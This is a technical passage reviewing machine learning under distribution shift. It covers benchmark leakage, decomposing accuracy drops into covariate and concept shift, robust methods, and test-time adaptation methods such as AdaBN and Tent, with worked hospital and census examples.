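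The first comes from the choice of settings. Even under DomainBed's rules, a researcher can narrow the range of settings in advance to values known to suit the test environment. Yu and colleagues measured the effect of such knowledge by comparing settings chosen on training environments with settings chosen on test environments. In one experiment, the test environments were photographs with grass, outdoor or water backgrounds, and settings chosen on training environments gave an average accuracy of 74.28%. Choosing separately for each test environment raised the average to 75.54%, a gain of 1.26 points, while making one choice for all three raised it to 75.01%, a gain of 0.73 points. In three other experiments, separate choices gained between 0.07 and 0.82 points, and a single choice gained less.

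These gains are small, but the differences that decide a ranking are also small, from 0.8 to 2 points in the DomainBed table. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend testing each trained model on several environments. The air-quality study did this, which limits how closely its settings could fit any one state.

The second leak comes from pretraining. Most of these methods start from a network already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Yu and colleagues adapted such a network to the training environments either by retraining only the last layer, which relies mostly on what the network learned from ImageNet, or by retraining the whole network, which relies more on the training environments. They also compared each test environment with ImageNet using the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of images.

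| Test environment | Distance from ImageNet | Accuracy, last layer retrained | Accuracy, whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, real photographs | 57 | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| Office-Home, clip art | 92 | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| PACS, art paintings | 128 | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

Learning more from the training environments raises accuracy by 31 points when the test images are sketches, but lowers it by 4 when they are photographs. Yu and colleagues conclude that in many common settings, accuracy in the test environment comes mainly from pretraining on ImageNet. If so, an algorithm could move up the ranking by preserving what the network learned in pretraining, without generalising any better from the training environments.

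They recommend self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without their labels, or no pretraining at all. With one self-supervised version of the 50-layer network, retraining the whole network gave 57.3% on Office-Home and retraining only the last layer gave 43.4%, so the suspicious pattern disappeared. This doesn't prove that the leak was gone, because self-supervised features may just be less suited to retraining only the last layer.

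A developer who wants an accurate model can still reasonably use pretraining, because a huge and varied set of photographs can substitute for a sample of the test inputs if the buyer's images are likely to resemble some of them. But pretraining is a problem for researchers who want to know what an algorithm contributes when the test distribution is unknown.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) goes further and calls the benchmarking of domain generalisation contradictory. A test environment is no longer unseen once researchers have evaluated a model on it, and they reuse the same few test sets many times over the life of a benchmark. The book accepts that researchers need some way to monitor progress. But a method that has done well in years of comparisons on PACS has in effect been selected on PACS, and only a test in a new environment can show how much of its advantage remains.

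### Dividing a loss of accuracy between two kinds of shift

All methods that reweight inputs, with or without test data, assume covariate shift, so it matters how often real shifts are of this kind. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) developed a way to divide a model's drop in performance into a part due to changes in the distribution of X and a part due to changes in the distribution of Y given X.

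The difficulty is that Y given X can be compared only at inputs that occur in both distributions. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared distribution S, which is concentrated on inputs that are common in both:

s(x) ∝ p_train(x) p_test(x) / (p_train(x) + p_test(x)).

Let R_train(x) be the model's expected loss at input x when outcomes follow the training distribution, and R_test(x) the same when they follow the test distribution. The increase in loss is then the sum of three terms:

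- E_S[R_train(x)] − E_train[R_train(x)], the effect of moving from the training inputs to the shared inputs
- E_S[R_test(x) − R_train(x)], the effect of the change in Y given X, on the shared inputs
- E_test[R_test(x)] − E_S[R_test(x)], the effect of moving from the shared inputs to the test inputs.

For example, suppose a hospital trains a model on younger and older adults, and a second hospital also uses it on children.

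| | Younger adults | Older adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training cases | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Share of test cases | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Share of the shared distribution | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Error rate at the first hospital | 10% | 20% | unknown |
| Error rate at the second hospital | 15% | 25% | 40% |

The overall error rate rises from 12.5% to 30%. On the shared distribution, it is 14% with the first hospital's outcomes and 19% with the second's. Of the 17.5-point rise, 1.5 points come from a larger share of older adults, 5 from a change in Y given X, and 11 from types of patients who were rare or absent in the training data.

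If the first term is large, the developer can reweight the training data, because those data contain enough of the difficult cases. If the second is large, the developer needs new features or new outcomes. If the third is large, the developer needs outcomes for the new kind of patient.

Cai and colleagues estimate the terms by training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, as in ordinary importance weighting. But they weight each training case in proportion to p_test(x) / (p_train(x) + p_test(x)). This ratio cannot exceed 1, so a few cases cannot dominate as they can with a density ratio. The method can explain a failure but cannot predict it, because it needs some labelled test cases.

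The third term involves a convention. Any change in Y given X for children counts as a shift in X, because nobody knows how the model would have done on children at the first hospital. Chen and Xia (2026) formalize the underlying problem in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. Without full overlap, the usual measure of the change in Y given X, averaged over the test inputs, can take any value. They instead pair training inputs with test inputs so that the two inputs in a pair are close on average, and compare the outcomes within each pair. A child would typically be paired with one of the youngest adults.

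Their measure is always well defined, but it includes how much the outcome changes between the two sets of inputs, as well as any real change in the relation between X and Y. Suppose y = x² everywhere, the training inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1] and the test inputs over [1, 2]. The relation is the same in both, but the outcomes within a pair differ by 2 on average, so the measured change in Y given X is 2.

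### The same shift with and without a missing feature

Cai and colleagues tried their decomposition on 2018 US census data, where the task was to predict whether a person has a job. A model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate there but only 61% accurate in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. The decomposition attributed much of the drop to a change in Y given X. When they added education and retrained the model, still only on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

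Whether a shift counts as covariate shift depends partly on which features the data include. By recording more features, a developer may be able to turn a shift in Y given X into a shift in X, without any data from the place where the model will be used. Guessing which feature is missing helps, but the decomposition can't identify it.

In two further tests, Cai and colleagues distorted the age distribution of the training data. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate in the general population, and the decomposition mainly blamed inputs that were rare or absent in training. Training on people of all ages raised the accuracy to 73%. In the other test, young people were merely overrepresented. The first term was now larger, which suggested reweighting, and reweighting raised the accuracy from 69% to 80%. (The two tests must differ in other ways too, since the reweighted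 model ended up more accurate than the one with new data.)

Knowing the test inputs clearly helped here, with a gain of 11 points on real records, although the researchers created the shift. The gain is also notable because the model was a random forest, and in theory, weights should help such a flexible model less.

Test inputs were much less useful for classifying land use in satellite images. The training images were from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, with a different mix of regions. A method called DANN uses unlabelled test images to learn features whose distribution looks the same in training and test. DANN reduced the loss due to the distribution of the features. But the relation between the features and the labels changed more between training and test than it did with unweighted training, and the final accuracy was no better. Judging DANN by how similar the two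 sets of features looked would therefore have been misleading.

Cai and colleagues also mention Epic's sepsis model, which did "substantially worse" in use than its vendor had claimed. We can't tell which kind of shift was responsible from the first version's low scores or the second version's better ones. Retuning on a hospital's own outcomes, as with the second version, can correct either kind. AUROC makes the cause harder to identify, because a hospital whose patients all have similar risks tends to get a lower score even if the model estimates every risk correctly. A hospital could apply the decomposition to its own records, but it would need a loss defined for each patient, such as the squared error of the predicted risk.

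### How much of real shift is covariate shift

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the decomposition on a larger scale in 2023. Their testbed, WhyShift, uses five data sets from the US census and from traffic records. They looked at 169 pairs of a training and a test environment in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87.2% of these pairs, a change in Y given X accounted for more than half of the drop, and in 70.2% for more than 60% of it. (Elsewhere the paper puts the share of pairs with mainly this kind of shift at 80%.)

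For each of seven examples, they also trained 22 kinds of model, each with 200 choices of settings, and checked how well accuracy in the training environment predicted accuracy in the test environment. The last column gives R², the share of the variation in test accuracy explained by a straight-line relation with training accuracy.

| Data, training → test | Drop in accuracy, points | Part of the drop due to Y given X | R² |
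|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health coverage, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly young → mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

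The shifts between places all mainly changed the distribution of Y given X. The shift over time mainly changed the distribution of X. So did the last example, which Liu and colleagues made by resampling Californians by age because they had found so few natural shifts of this kind.

The R² column shows how closely models' test accuracy followed their training accuracy. In the two examples where X changed most, models that did well in training also tended to do well in test, so a developer without test data could choose settings by ordinary validation. In the other five, training accuracy was a poor guide. But R² was only loosely related to the type of shift. The taxi data had the largest share of change in Y given X, yet their R² of 0.51 was higher than in the other four moves between places.

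Liu and colleagues counted only pairs with a large drop in accuracy, so these shares exclude shifts that hardly affect it. Many pairs also share a training environment, so the 169 pairs amount to far fewer than 169 independent observations. The records are short lists of facts about people or journeys, and they leave out a lot. For example, income in Puerto Rico depends on local wages and prices, which no column contains.

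The choice of environments also affects the conclusion. Liu and colleagues took several data sets that researchers often use to study shifts between demographic groups, trained a model on the largest group and applied it to the smallest, for instance from white men to non-white women. They then calculated the relative regret, which is the model's extra error compared with the best model for the smaller group, as a share of the best model's error. If the transferred model is wrong 15% of the time and the best one 10%, the relative regret is 50%. It was small in these data sets, so the relation between inputs and outcome largely carried over. A researcher who had tested only on them would have concluded that changes in Y given X are a minor issue.

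In a later paper, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues analysed 7,650 pairs from three tabular data sets and again found that changes in Y given X were more common than changes in X. They say the reverse is true of images. An image usually contains everything a person needs to label it, so the right label seldom depends on where the photograph was taken.

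The two kinds of data therefore pose different problems for reweighting. Image benchmarks come close to covariate shift, but a training set of photographs may contain nothing like a sketch, and reweighting the photographs cannot add one. Hospital and census records often have better overlap between training and test data, but the relation between inputs and labels is more likely to change. In most of the WhyShift pairs, even exact density ratios could not correct the larger part of the drop in performance.

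### Robust methods on the same data

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised August 2025) expands WhyShift, the longest-running comparison on tabular data, to eight data sets, 172 pairs of environments, 45 methods and 90,000 combinations of method and settings. Robust methods, which train for a declared set of shifts, did no better than ordinary ones, and changes in Y given X were still the most common kind of shift.

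Wang and colleagues then found that DRO's performance depended more on the type of underlying model, such as LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and on the choice of settings than on the shape or size of the declared set, where theoretical work has concentrated. The 2023 version had already reported that DRO was very sensitive to its settings, a drawback for a method intended for cases without test data to tune on.

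The guarantees for DRO apply only if the declared set contains the test distribution, so this comparison does not refute them. A set that allows only X to shift, for example, does not contain the shift from California to Puerto Rico. The comparison does show that the usual sets, tuned in the usual ways, have not matched the shifts between these states and cities well enough to offset the accuracy lost by using them.

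Liu and colleagues had more success with a small labelled validation set from the test environment, which they report "goes a long way". They also developed a way to decide where to collect labels. It fits one model to each environment on the shared inputs, then uses a small decision tree to find where the models' predictions differ most. The differences between California and Puerto Rico were large for college-educated people in management, business and education jobs, so a developer who can afford only a few hundred labels could start with that group.

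### What a visible shift reveals about a hidden one

*Beyond Reweighting* (2024) examines a related problem in experimental science, where many sites repeat the same study and researchers use the results at an old site to predict the effect at a new one. The usual approach reweights the old participants to resemble the new ones. Across 680 studies at 65 sites, the confidence intervals still contained the new site's result less often than they should after this adjustment, so something other than the participants' recorded characteristics had also changed.

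However, when both shifts were put on a standardised scale, the change in the recorded characteristics often gave an upper bound on this remaining change. If participants at two sites had similar recorded characteristics, the unexplained difference between the sites' results was usually small too.

This reassurance does not extend to the worst case. Ben-David and colleagues construct examples in which the inputs look almost identical in training and test but every label differs. The replication data suggest that these sites did not differ in that way, perhaps because many small differences between places affect both the recorded and the unrecorded characteristics. If the same holds for prediction models, a sample of test inputs would help developers judge how far to trust the model, even where reweighting fails. A developer without such a sample at the end of training could still make this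 check once the first test inputs arrive.

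## Adapting after deployment, when test inputs start to arrive

One could reply to Kuang and colleagues that test data are missing only during training. A deployed model receives test inputs from its first day of use, and the developer can use them to correct it, though they come without outcomes and often only a few at a time.

| What changes | What the system keeps from training | What it has to observe | First prediction that can benefit |
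|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weights, followed by retraining | The labelled training set | A stream of inputs, even one per round | Second round |
| Averages used inside the network | The trained network | A varied batch of inputs | First batch |
| The network's parameters, to make its predictions more confident | The trained network | Usually many batches | Second batch |
| Uncertainty about the parameters, separately for each input | A second trained network and a summary of the training inputs | The input itself | First input |

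The first row is importance weighting, which retrains the model on the original labelled examples. The next two rows are test-time adaptation, which usually changes the model without using those examples. Test-time adaptation therefore suits a hospital that bought a model but never received the vendor's training records.

### Updating importance weights as inputs drift

*Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended importance weighting to inputs whose distribution keeps changing. Its method, Accous, still assumes covariate shift and a density ratio with an upper limit.

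The difficulty is deciding how far back to look. The latest few inputs give a very noisy estimate of the ratio, while older inputs may come from a distribution that no longer applies. Accous therefore runs several estimators at once, over periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. Each round has four steps:

1. New unlabelled inputs arrive.
2. Each estimator, a logistic regression that tells training inputs from test inputs, takes one step to reduce its error on them.
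3. A second algorithm averages the estimators' parameters, giving more weight to those that have done well so far.
4. The average yields a density ratio, and the model retrains on the labelled training set with the new weights.

The number of active estimators grows with the logarithm of the round, so only about ten are active at round 1,000. In one test, the distribution switched at regular intervals, and the algorithm gave the most weight to the estimator whose period matched the interval.

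With n training examples and T rounds, the average excess test loss is at most of the order

1/√n + max{(V/T)^(1/3), 1/√T},

ignoring logarithms. V adds up the changes in the input distribution from each round to the next. If the distribution changes by the same amount v every round, V/T is about v, so the second term levels off near v^(1/3), and drift has to be eight times slower to halve it. The first term stays the same however many test inputs arrive, because all the outcomes come from the training set. The bound also assumes that the true ratio has the form that the estimators fit.

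Zhang and colleagues tested Accous over 10,000 rounds of five inputs each. The table shows average errors when the distribution switched back and forth between two fixed ones.

| Data | Model left unchanged | KLIEP on the latest five inputs | One estimator using all past inputs | Accous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 37.9% | 37.0% | 39.2% | 36.5% |
| Breast cancer | 9.9% | 6.5% | 4.7% | 3.7% |
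| Digits | 11.3% | 11.0% | 13.7% | 9.5% |
| Objects | 34.8% | 34.3% | 32.6% | 31.1% |

Using all past inputs was worse than not adapting at all in two of the four cases. But when the shift was gradual, it had a lower error than Accous on the breast cancer data (3.6% against 4.6%). The gains on the diabetes data are small compared with the differences between runs.

These shifts were artificial, but Zhang and colleagues also tested a real one by training on US school yearbook photographs from before 1945 and then streaming later ones in chronological order, ten per round. The estimator that used all past inputs did well for about 400 rounds and then got worse. Accous had the lowest error of all the methods.

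### Adapting the network without its training set

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature using its mean and standard deviation from training. Adaptive batch normalisation, or AdaBN, estimates these two numbers again from the test inputs. In effect, it replaces a feature value z by

(σ_train / σ_test)(z − μ_test) + μ_train.

If a new camera halves every value of a feature, this restores the original values exactly.

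Tent, a widely used method from 2021, also trains the normalisation layers to lower the entropy of the network's predictions on each batch. A prediction of 70% for one class and 30% for another has an entropy of 0.88 bits, while a prediction of 95% and 5% has 0.29 bits. Lowering entropy helps only if the changes that make the network more confident also make it more accurate. A network can reach zero entropy by giving every input the same label with complete confidence, and adaptation sometimes moves it towards this state, which researchers call collapse.

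Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, calculated how long such methods take to recover from a shift. For a simple method that takes one training step per batch, the number of batches until the excess loss stays below ε with high probability is of the order

C / (B α² ε),

apart from a logarithmic factor. B is the batch size, and C is 1 for independent inputs and larger for correlated ones, such as consecutive video frames. α measures how well the substitute goal, such as lower entropy, agrees with the real goal of lower loss, and halving it makes recovery take four times as long. If the two goals differ systematically, some error remains however long the method runs. Zhou and colleagues also proved that no method that learns only from these noisy signals can do much better.

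According to the formula, recovery takes about the same total number of inputs for any batch size. In a simulation, it took 324 batches of one, 82 of four, 19 of 16 and six of 64, all between 300 and 400 inputs in total. But the number depends heavily on α. With batches of 16, raising α from 0.05 to 0.5 reduced the recovery time from 322 batches to four. Measuring α requires outcomes, so a developer who has only inputs cannot predict the recovery time.

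Zhou and colleagues then ran Tent on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. They varied how strongly the images in the stream were correlated over time.

| Correlation in the stream | Measured α | Change in accuracy, points | Corruptions on which Tent helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.171 | +14.7 | 15 of 15 |
| Weak | 0.157 | +13.7 | 15 of 15 |
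| Moderate | 0.090 | +3.6 | 12 of 15 |
| Strong | −0.028 | −12.7 | 0 of 15 |

The kinds of images and corruptions stayed the same, so the order alone turned a large gain into a large loss. Many real streams are also ordered, such as a hospital's inputs, which may come from one ward at a time or change with the flu season.

### When aligning features does harm

AdaBN can fail even with plenty of data. In *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, Burns and Steinhardt (2021) gave it all the unlabelled test images at once and found that it still reduced accuracy on several shifts.

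| Test images | Original network | With AdaBN |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 38.1% | 46.9% |
| ImageNet with altered textures and styles | 7.1% | 10.2% |
| ImageNet, no shift | 76.1% | 75.6% |
| ImageNetV2, a repeat of the original data collection | 63.2% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) with a black border | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| TinyImageNet with a black border | 22.6% | 11.8% |

AdaBN computes one mean and one standard deviation per feature over all positions in the image. The black border changes both, so AdaBN also rescales the centre of the image, which has not changed. Adding a border rarely changes the correct label, so this is close to covariate shift.

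A change in the mix of classes causes a similar error. Suppose a feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, around 2 for sick patients and −2 for healthy ones. If both groups are equally common in training, a cut-off at zero is wrong for 2.3% of patients. If seven-eighths of the test patients are healthy, the overall mean falls to −1.5. AdaBN moves the mean back to zero, so healthy patients now average −0.5. The cut-off is wrong for 31% of them, and the overall error rises to 27%.

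In an extreme test, Burns and Steinhardt applied AdaBN to corrupted CIFAR-10 images from a single class, and accuracy fell below 50%. Accuracy stayed high when they adapted only the first 21 of the network's 37 normalisation layers. Early layers mostly respond to edges and colours, which depend less on the class.

AdaBN and importance weighting correct almost opposite kinds of shift. Importance weighting assumes that the same inputs occur with different frequencies. AdaBN works best if the frequencies stay the same and every input changes in the same way. In another of Burns and Steinhardt's examples, one class consists of two equally large groups, centred at −9 and −1, and the classifier's cut-off is at zero. If the first group grows to three-quarters of the class, the classifier still gets most of the second group right. But aligning the class's mean and standard deviation with their training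 values moves the centre of the second group to about 1.9, so the classifier misclassifies about 95% of that group.

Matching the whole distribution of features instead of two numbers does not remove the problem. Danda, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, train a small network to clean up each image before it reaches an unchanged classifier. Their method stores the features of the training images but not the labels. In their example, the training data form two crescent-shaped classes, and the test data are a rotated copy. Two different rotations make the inputs match perfectly, but one of them swaps the classes. They prove that the method can find the right solution if it starts close enough, which requires the original classifier to already be reasonably accurate on the shifted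 data.

### Small batches, long runs and the choice of settings

A small batch gives poor estimates of means and standard deviations. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) reports that Tent's performance on corrupted CIFAR-10 varied greatly between batch sizes of 1 and 16, and much less above 16. Newer methods work better with small batches. *The Golden Subspace* (2026) recommends at least 16 to 32 inputs per batch for its method but reports reasonable results with four. In *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025), adapting to one image at a time raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 41.83% to 43.53%, almost as large a gain as with batches of 64.

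Collapse remains a problem even for methods that need only one input. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) describes a safeguard that regularly reclassifies a bank of stored examples, measures the share assigned the most common label, and resets the model if that share gets too large. In one of the paper's test protocols, Tent's average accuracy on ImageNet-C was 24%, ranging from 70% on brightened images to 1.5% on foggy ones.

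Short tests can miss collapse because it may take a long time to develop. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) considers the standard benchmarks unsuitable for judging long-term stability and instead uses longer streams of changing corruptions. Inputs may also arrive faster than the model can adapt. In more than 750 timed evaluations, *Tempora* (2026) found that how methods ranked without a time limit did not predict how they ranked under time pressure.

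Developers also have to choose settings such as the size of each training step, usually without labelled test data. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), an early benchmark of ten algorithms, found that good settings are very hard to choose. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) compared several rules for choosing settings without test labels. These rules generally did clearly worse than choosing with labels, and the ranking of the adaptation methods could change. But the gap was not always large. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the MEMO method reached 59.3% to 61.1% accuracy under these rules and 61.3% with test labels, compared with 53.6% for the unadapted network.

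### Using a single new input

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, adjust a model separately for each new input x*. They use a Bayesian network, which averages the predictions of many possible parameter values, weighting each by its plausibility. Normally this plausibility depends only on the training data and a fixed prior, but their prior also depends on x*.

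For an outcome of 0 or 1, the new input x* multiplies the prior by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a 1 that the parameters give for x*. This factor is 0.25 if p is 50% and about 0.01 if p is 99%, so it favours parameters that give a probability near 50%. It makes the model less certain about x* if the training data are consistent with many different predictions, but has little effect if they already narrow the prediction down. For example, if a feature never varies in training, its coefficient could be almost anything, but this only matters for a patient with a different value of that feature.

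Repeating the full calculation for every input would be slow. Slavutsky and Blei therefore train a second network that takes x* and a summary of the training inputs, and returns an approximate distribution over the parameters of the last layer. To train this network they need examples of shifted data, which they create by drawing many small random samples from the training set, some of which differ from the full set by chance. They treat the samples as synthetic environments and penalise differences in performance between them.

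The paper proves that, with enough random samples of the training data, at least one will probably be close to the unknown test distribution, provided that the test data contain no new kinds of input. But the number needed can be enormous. In the experiments with photographs of faces, 90% of the training images and 10% of the test images had a certain attribute, such as heavy makeup. The chance that a random sample of 20 training images contains at least 18 without the attribute is less than one in 10¹⁵, and the method drew only about 500 samples, so the theorem cannot explain the results of these experiments. The method was still more accurate than three other uncertainty methods in all six of the paper's image experiments.

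### Detecting a shift and abstaining

The developer can also use new inputs to decide when not to rely on the model. A 2022 method by Jang and colleagues detects covariate shift by training a classifier to tell current inputs from training inputs. If the classifier does clearly better than chance on inputs it was not trained on, the distribution has changed. Zhang and colleagues object that this does not show how to update the model, but a hospital may only need to know when to stop using the model.

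However, a detected shift can be harmless. Slavutsky and Blei compare two models that each take a single input and will be used across its full range. The first model's training data lie close to the point where the prediction changes from 0 to 1, and the second's lie only at the two extremes. A detector would report a shift for both, but only the second model is likely to do badly, because its training data don't include the cases that determine where the cut-off should be. Such a detector can also miss a change in Y given X.

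The hospital can let the model abstain on individual cases and pass them to a clinician, instead of switching it off entirely. In the earlier example, the model was trained on adults, but half of the second hospital's patients are children. If the model abstains on children, its error rate falls from 30% across all patients to 20% on the adults it still handles, but clinicians have to assess half the patients without it. This rule needs only the patient's age, so the hospital can apply it from the first patient.

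Less obvious cases require a reliable measure of confidence. On ImageNet-C, Burns and Steinhardt found an average gap of 12 percentage points between the network's confidence and its accuracy, which AdaBN reduced to 5.2. On ImageNetV2, AdaBN reduced the gap only from 10.6 to 10.3. Entropy minimisation is riskier here because it raises confidence whether or not the predictions are right. After adaptation, a model that abstains only when its confidence is low could stop abstaining on the cases it gets wrong.

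### Which uses can benefit

Adaptation comes too late for a hospital deciding whether to buy a model, and for most of the first patients. How much it helps later depends on the time between shifts. Zhou and colleagues bound the share of time during which the excess loss is above its target by

δ + (K + 1)τ/T,

where K is the number of shifts, τ is the recovery time, T is the length of the stream and δ is the chance of missing the target after recovery. If recovery takes 300 inputs and the distribution shifts every 30,000, recovery takes up 1% of the stream. If it shifts every 600, recovery takes up half. A website might receive 300 inputs in a few seconds, but a ward with 20 admissions a day needs 15 days.

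Rare inputs benefit least from adaptation because the common cases determine most of the correction. A type of patient that makes up one in 1,000 cases will probably not appear among the first 300. Conditioning on the single input can still show that the prediction is uncertain, but it can't supply the missing outcomes.

A model that is used only once has no later round in which to improve. But if that use covers many cases at once, such as a year's grant applications, the developer can collect all the inputs and apply ordinary importance weighting before making any predictions.

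The reply to Kuang and colleagues is strongest when inputs are plentiful, drift is slow and the developer still has the labelled training set, as in the yearbook test. It also requires the distribution of Y given X to stay the same, but that distribution often changed in the tabular data of Liu, Wang and colleagues. When it changes, the developer needs new labels. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) describes a method for labelling selected batches within a fixed budget. A hospital may not need to request labels, because it often learns during treatment which patients developed sepsis.
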